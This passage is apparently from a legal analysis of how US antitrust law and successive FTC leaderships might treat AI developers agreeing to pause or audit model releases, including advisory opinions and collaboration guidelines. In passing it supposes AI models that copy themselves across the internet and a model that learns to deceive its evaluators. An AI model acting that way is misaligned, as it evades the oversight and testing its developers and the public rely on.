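The investigation could still affect a later antitrust case in two ways. If the FTC demanded internal safety records, it might find messages between rival developers about slowing down. But an FTC investigation over dangerous products also gives a company a new reason of its own to delay a risky model. Alder could say that it held its model back to avoid harming customers and getting into trouble with the FTC, not because of Birch's plans. Under *Ethyl*, that independent reason would help Alder's defense.

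The FTC does not appear to have announced any antitrust action over an AI pause by early December 2026, and there is no public sign of an antitrust investigation, though a confidential one is possible. FTCWatch (2026), a newsletter about the agency, ran headlines about many other matters between October 27 and November 10, including suits over restaurant software fees and contact lens prices. Its main news about Ferguson and AI was that he had become a vice chair of the President's "Super Intelligence Force", a group that coordinates the federal response to AI risks.

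### What their positions imply for the four forms of restraint

The table is inferred from what Khan, Ferguson and Meador have done and said on other subjects. It shows how each would probably see the law, not whether the President would allow a case.

| Form | Khan | Ferguson | Meador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel pause | Might look at the combined effect | Probably lawful without signs of coordination | Probably lawful without signs of collusion |
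| Public offer to pause | Probably a violation | Probably a violation if plainly aimed at rivals | A natural standalone case |
| Signed pause | Almost certainly a violation | Almost certainly a violation | Almost certainly a violation |
| Audited release condition | Suspect, especially if the industry controls the evaluator | Suspect, especially if small rivals cannot afford the test | Suspect if it excludes rivals, but perhaps worth a study first |

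These leaders' response to a signed pause is the easiest to predict. Khan does not accept that good purposes excuse an illegal deal, Ferguson broke up the truck agreement, and Meador names collusion as the problem antitrust should address. Any of them might still decide, as a matter of priorities, that a short pause after a real emergency was not worth a lawsuit.

The FTC's long record of invitation-to-collude cases, which Republican and Democratic commissioners have both supported, is a better guide to their likely views on a public offer than anything they have said about AI. Ferguson would probably pay close attention to motive. If Alder offered to pause just after taking the lead, he might see another attempt to shield a leading company from competition. Meador has a different reason to be interested, since a contested case about a conditional safety promise would answer a question that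 no court has decided.

Khan is the most likely of the three to challenge a parallel pause, because her policy statement allows the FTC to add up the effects of similar conduct. But her noncompete cases all involved a contract that restricted someone. A parallel pause would be hard to challenge under Ferguson, because he insists on an injury to competition.

The details of an audited release condition matter more than which commissioner reviews it. Khan distrusts industries that police themselves, so a test that the developers wrote and controlled would worry her. Ferguson would ask whether the test kept small companies out. An independent evaluator, published standards and low fees would address much of what both might object to, but the promise not to sell a model that failed would remain an issue.

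### If a later FTC examines a pause that this one tolerated

Suppose Alder and Birch sign a pause agreement in 2027, the White House likes it, and the FTC leaves it alone. The companies end the pause in June 2028. A new President takes office in January 2029 and appoints commissioners who think the companies used safety as an excuse to protect their profits.

The new commissioners could bring a case, because Congress has set no deadline for an FTC order against an unfair method of competition. After so long, though, the agency would need a good reason to think the conduct might happen again. The Justice Department would generally have five years from the end of the agreement, until June 2033, to bring criminal charges. Customers would usually have four years to sue for damages, regardless of either administration's views.

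The companies would want to argue that the government knew about the pause and did not object. The Supreme Court rejected much the same defense in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). In the 1930s, large oil companies bought surplus gasoline to support prices, and they argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Court said the buying programs would have had no immunity even if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them", because Congress had set a formal approval procedure and the companies had not followed it. Official tolerance might persuade a prosecutor to be lenient or a judge to order a milder remedy, but it would not make the pause legal.

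The Clean Truck Partnership shows how quickly the FTC's attitude can change. The manufacturers signed it while Khan was chair, and her FTC did not publicly challenge it. Two years later, Ferguson's FTC made them disavow it. The law had not changed in between, though California had lost its federal approvals.

A Democratic administration would not necessarily be more lenient toward a joint pause than the Trump administration. Hanley and Rao, who called the exemption request a ruse, hope for "real leadership" in Washington, but they distrust the companies' motives much as Ferguson does. A future chair who shared Khan's views might ask why the Trump administration had tolerated the pause and whether the companies had received a political favor. Alder and Birch would need records from 2027 showing what their models could do and why a joint pause seemed necessary. Evidence that they had merely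 pleased the White House would not help and might make the new commissioners more suspicious.

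## Assurances the FTC can give and how long they last

Without a new law, the FTC can offer AI developers only a promise about its own future cases. The firmest promise is an advisory opinion from the commissioners, which protects the companies that asked for it until the Commission withdraws it. Customers, state attorneys general and the Justice Department could still challenge an agreement to pause. The FTC can also publish guidelines or announce that it will not bring a certain kind of case, but these give a particular company less protection.

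| Assurance | Who issues it | What the companies disclose | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission opinion | The commissioners | Their names and all material facts | The FTC, for what the companies did in good faith before the withdrawal | The Commission withdraws it and notifies the companies |
| Staff opinion | FTC staff | The same | Nobody | The Commission withdraws it and can also sue |
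| Guidelines | The FTC, often with the Justice Department | Nothing | Nobody, though the agencies normally follow them | Either agency withdraws its support |
| Statement that no case will follow | The Commission, or one official speaking alone | Usually nothing | Nobody | A new statement or a change of mind |

### Advisory opinions

An advisory opinion is the FTC's written answer to a company that asks about something it plans to do. Under the FTC's procedural rules (*16 CFR Part 1*, as of September 2026), the commissioners will consider a request if it raises a substantial or novel question without clear precedent, or concerns a subject of significant public interest. A joint safety restriction on AI models would meet both tests. But the commissioners promise an answer only "where practicable", and they have authorised their staff to handle other requests.

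The companies must identify everyone involved and state every fact they consider material. The FTC's 2015 *Guidance From Staff of the Bureau of Competition’s Health Care Division* lists the questions that staff are likely to ask, including why the companies could not use a less restrictive arrangement. That question would be awkward for Alder and Birch. If they answered that neither could afford to hold back a dangerous model while the other kept selling, they would be blaming competition for the danger, as the engineers did in 1978.

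The FTC publishes the request along with the opinion. The companies can ask it to keep trade secrets confidential, but the main terms of their agreement would normally become public. They may also be unable to withdraw the request to avoid a bad answer, because staff generally refuse such withdrawals.

Under the FTC's rules, if a company relies in good faith on an opinion from the commissioners, the Commission "will not proceed against the requesting party" over what it did as a result. The company must have disclosed all the relevant facts, and it must stop promptly if the FTC notifies it that the advice no longer stands. A staff opinion doesn't include this promise, so the Commission can withdraw it and start a case.

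Most companies get the weaker kind of opinion, from FTC staff, even when they ask for one from the commissioners. Most advisory opinions concern health care, and the commissioners issued only nine of the more than 100 that the FTC gave in that sector between 1982 and 2015. The FTC's *Advisory Opinions*, an online index, lists 387 across all subjects, including some on energy labels and funeral price lists.

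### Which AI agreements would suit an opinion

The FTC answers questions only about future conduct. If Alder and Birch asked about a pause they had already begun, the agency would refuse to answer and might investigate them. They could prepare before asking, for example by working out how a test would operate, as long as they had not yet agreed on the restriction itself. Staying within that limit would be hard, because two companies can't describe a joint plan to the FTC without discussing its terms.

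An opinion usually takes at least several months. Developers who discovered in March that their models could copy themselves across the internet could not wait until August for permission to stop. An audited release condition suits the process better, because the companies could seek an opinion on the condition before any model failed to meet it.

FTC staff prefer questions that do not depend on market power, and the rules discourage requests that would need "extensive investigation, clinical study, testing, or collateral inquiry". Staff could assess a signed pause fairly easily, but they would probably say it looks illegal per se. An audited release condition has a better chance of approval but is harder to assess, because the FTC might need to know how much of the market the developers supplied and whether the evaluator's test measured a real danger. Staff generally rely on what the companies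 send them and cannot compel outsiders to help, so they might decline to answer.

An opinion could be most useful for a public offer to pause, because usually only the FTC can challenge an offer that nobody accepts. Alder would have to request the opinion before making the offer. The FTC is unlikely to approve "We will stop if Birch stops", though it might accept a more general statement about the conditions for a safe pause. Either way, Birch would learn what Alder was considering once the FTC published the request.

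The FTC ordinarily refuses to advise on conduct that it is already investigating or that is part of a current proceeding involving any government agency. Its consumer protection inquiry into AI labs probably would not prevent a request for advice about a pause, because the inquiry concerns different conduct. The subscribers' lawsuit is private, so it should not prevent a request either.

### The withdrawn guidelines on collaboration

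Guidelines explain how an agency will analyse a type of conduct. Any company can use them without applying or disclosing its plans. In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department issued joint guidelines on collaborations between competitors. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Regarding Guidance* describes two "safety zones" in them, where the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful:

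- Companies could generally collaborate if they had no more than 20% of each affected market between them.
- Companies could generally do research together if at least three independent rivals had the means and the incentive to do similar research.

Leading AI developers would probably have been too large for the first zone. The second protected joint research, so it might have covered a joint project to build a safety test, but it would not have covered an agreement to stop research. Neither zone would have protected a signed pause that was illegal per se.

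Companies also relied on a third zone, for exchanges of information, from 1996 guidelines on health care. A third party had to collect the information, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute, and the data had to be combined so that nobody could tell which company had supplied what. Those conditions make sense for wage surveys but would exclude most AI safety warnings. If Alder's model has learned to deceive evaluators, Birch needs to hear about it within days and to know which training method caused it.

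The Biden administration withdrew the health care guidelines and then, in December 2024, the 2000 guidelines. It gave four reasons for the second withdrawal:

1. The guidelines did not reflect later court decisions.
2. They relied partly on policies the agencies had already withdrawn, and risked creating safe harbors that the antitrust statutes did not support.
3. Their analytical methods were out of date.
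4. They did not address newer technologies and practices, including AI and algorithmic pricing.

These were good reasons to revise the guidelines, but the agencies did not publish a replacement. Ferguson later said they had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment" and left millions of businesses without guidance.

On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, with comments due by April 24. In the Justice Department's announcement, they asked which topics and technologies the guidance should cover. Their examples included joint licensing, algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labor collaborations, but not AI safety. On July 1, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) said the agencies were still updating the guidelines. No new version appears to have come out by early December.

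### What commenters and experts want

In its comment to the inquiry, ITIF asked the agencies to restore all three safety zones and expand the one for information. Its discussion of AI is mostly about pricing software. It argues, for example, that competitors who use the same pricing algorithm have not necessarily agreed on prices. It does not mention agreements to hold back models, perhaps because comments were due before Anthropic's June offer. ITIF also wants the agencies to use Section 5 against invitations to collude that companies make through algorithms. So even a think tank that favors more freedom to collaborate accepts the legal theory that makes a public offer to pause risky.

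The Mercatus Center has requested a public commitment to the rule of reason. Such a commitment would be closer to what AI developers need, but it would not by itself excuse a promise to hold back models that failed a shared test.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The experts could say that existing law was good enough, or that companies needed an exemption or guidance. The Chamber reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. It does not name the experts or say how many held each view, so the survey is only a rough measure of professional opinion.

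One opponent of an exemption noted that American antitrust law has long disfavored exemptions, and thought the government should regulate frontier AI before release instead. Another admitted that the lack of an exemption might deter useful cooperation, but did not think this justified cluttering the law with special cases. Other opponents doubted that Congress would write a good exemption, or worried that new technology would soon make it obsolete. At least one expert was open to an exemption, writing that without one, or at least guidance, explicit coordination would put the law on "a slippery slope".

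Supporters of guidance thought it could reassure companies and limit what they did. One suggested that the FTC and the Justice Department respond promptly to requests for opinions about particular plans. Another preferred guidance because the agencies could amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress could change a law. That helps the public if the guidance turns out to be wrong, but it also makes guidance a weak basis for an agreement meant to last several years. Legislation, which Felstead preferred, makes more sense for such agreements because Congress could limit private suits as well as the agencies' own cases.

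The FTC could issue something close to the narrow waiver for safety conversations that Amodei requested from the government. An opinion or a public statement could let developers exchange test results and accident reports, but not release dates. The FTC could not waive a customer's right to sue under the Sherman Act. For the same reason, regulators could not grant the broad exemption that, according to Law360, AI companies later sought.

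### Statements that no case will follow

The FTC sometimes announces that it will not take enforcement action against a whole category of conduct. In February 2026 it said it would not enforce its children's privacy rule against companies that collected personal data solely to check a user's age, if they met detailed conditions, as *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) reports. It could issue a similar statement about AI safety talks. Developers would not have to file anything or name their partners, but they would not get the written promise about past conduct that comes with a Commission opinion. The Commission could also withdraw the statement quickly, as it did with its policy on health apps.

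A remark by one official is a weaker assurance still, because the other commissioners have not agreed to it. Officials have not given AI developers even this kind of assurance. A top American enforcer said the agencies need to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they are a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Ferguson distrusts companies that want an exemption. *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) shows why it would be a mistake for developers to take more comfort from the President's support for the White House accord.

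The oil companies in that case had plenty of official encouragement. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 gave companies antitrust immunity for following industry codes that the President had approved. In 1934 Harold Ickes, the Interior Secretary, who ran the oil industry's code, authorised an industry committee to help stabilise prices where price wars broke out. Large companies then paired up with small refiners, known as "dancing partners", and bought their surplus gasoline.

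The Supreme Court still upheld their convictions for price fixing, because they had not obtained the formal approval the Act required. The Court reasoned that if an official's informal support were enough, "virtual volunteers" would make national policy instead of Congress and the people it had authorised. It added that even a proper approval would have lapsed when the Act expired in June 1935, and the buying continued after that.

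If a President praised Alder and Birch for pausing, or an FTC commissioner urged them to, they would be in a similar position to the oil companies, which had no immunity. An advisory opinion is more formal, and the FTC's own rules limit what the agency can do after issuing one. But Congress has not said that an FTC opinion makes an agreement lawful, so an opinion cannot give companies immunity either.

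### A favorable opinion withdrawn after a year

Suppose Alder and Birch ask the FTC about an audited release condition, and the commissioners approve it:

- **March 1, 2028:** The Commission issues a favorable opinion, and the companies sign their agreement.
- **September 1, 2028:** Birch's new model fails the evaluator's test, and Birch holds it back for four months.
- **March 1, 2029:** Commissioners appointed by a new President withdraw the opinion and notify both companies.
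- **March 8, 2029:** Alder and Birch end the agreement.

The FTC could not bring a case over the year the opinion was in force, and the week the companies took to stop should count as prompt. Each company could still decide on its own to hold back a dangerous model afterwards. If the companies instead kept the agreement going until September 2029, the FTC could challenge the six months after the notice. It could also argue that they had lost their protection for the first year, because the rules protect only companies that stop promptly.

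Alder and Birch could lose the protection in other ways. If they had described the evaluator as independent without disclosing that Alder paid half its budget, they would not have given the FTC all the relevant facts. If they had replaced the test with a much stricter one after the opinion, the FTC could say it had never approved the new arrangement. If a third developer, Cedar, joined in June 2028, it might have no protection, since the FTC's promise covers only "the requesting party".

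The opinion would not prevent a customer from suing under the Sherman Act. A hospital that paid more for an older model because Birch withheld the new one in September 2028 would generally have until September 2032 to sue for three times its loss. Alder and Birch could cite the opinion, which might persuade the judge but would not be binding. The hospital could use the published request to prove the companies' agreement and its terms.

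State attorneys general and the Justice Department could also sue. The companies could ask the department for a business review letter, its equivalent of an advisory opinion. But the department and the FTC normally decide between themselves which of them will handle a request, so the companies might not get both a letter and an opinion. A criminal case is unlikely after so much disclosure. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company may defend itself by showing that the responsible agency misled it about what the law allowed. Alder and Birch could try that defense, though prosecutors might reply that the FTC does not enforce the criminal provisions of the Sherman Act.

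The opinion therefore leaves the companies exposed to the largest financial risk, because customers can seek damages and the FTC cannot. It mainly helps by keeping the FTC from using the approved year as grounds for an order that could restrict the companies for decades. If Alder and Birch had only a staff opinion, the new commissioners could seek such an order over everything the companies had done since March 2028.
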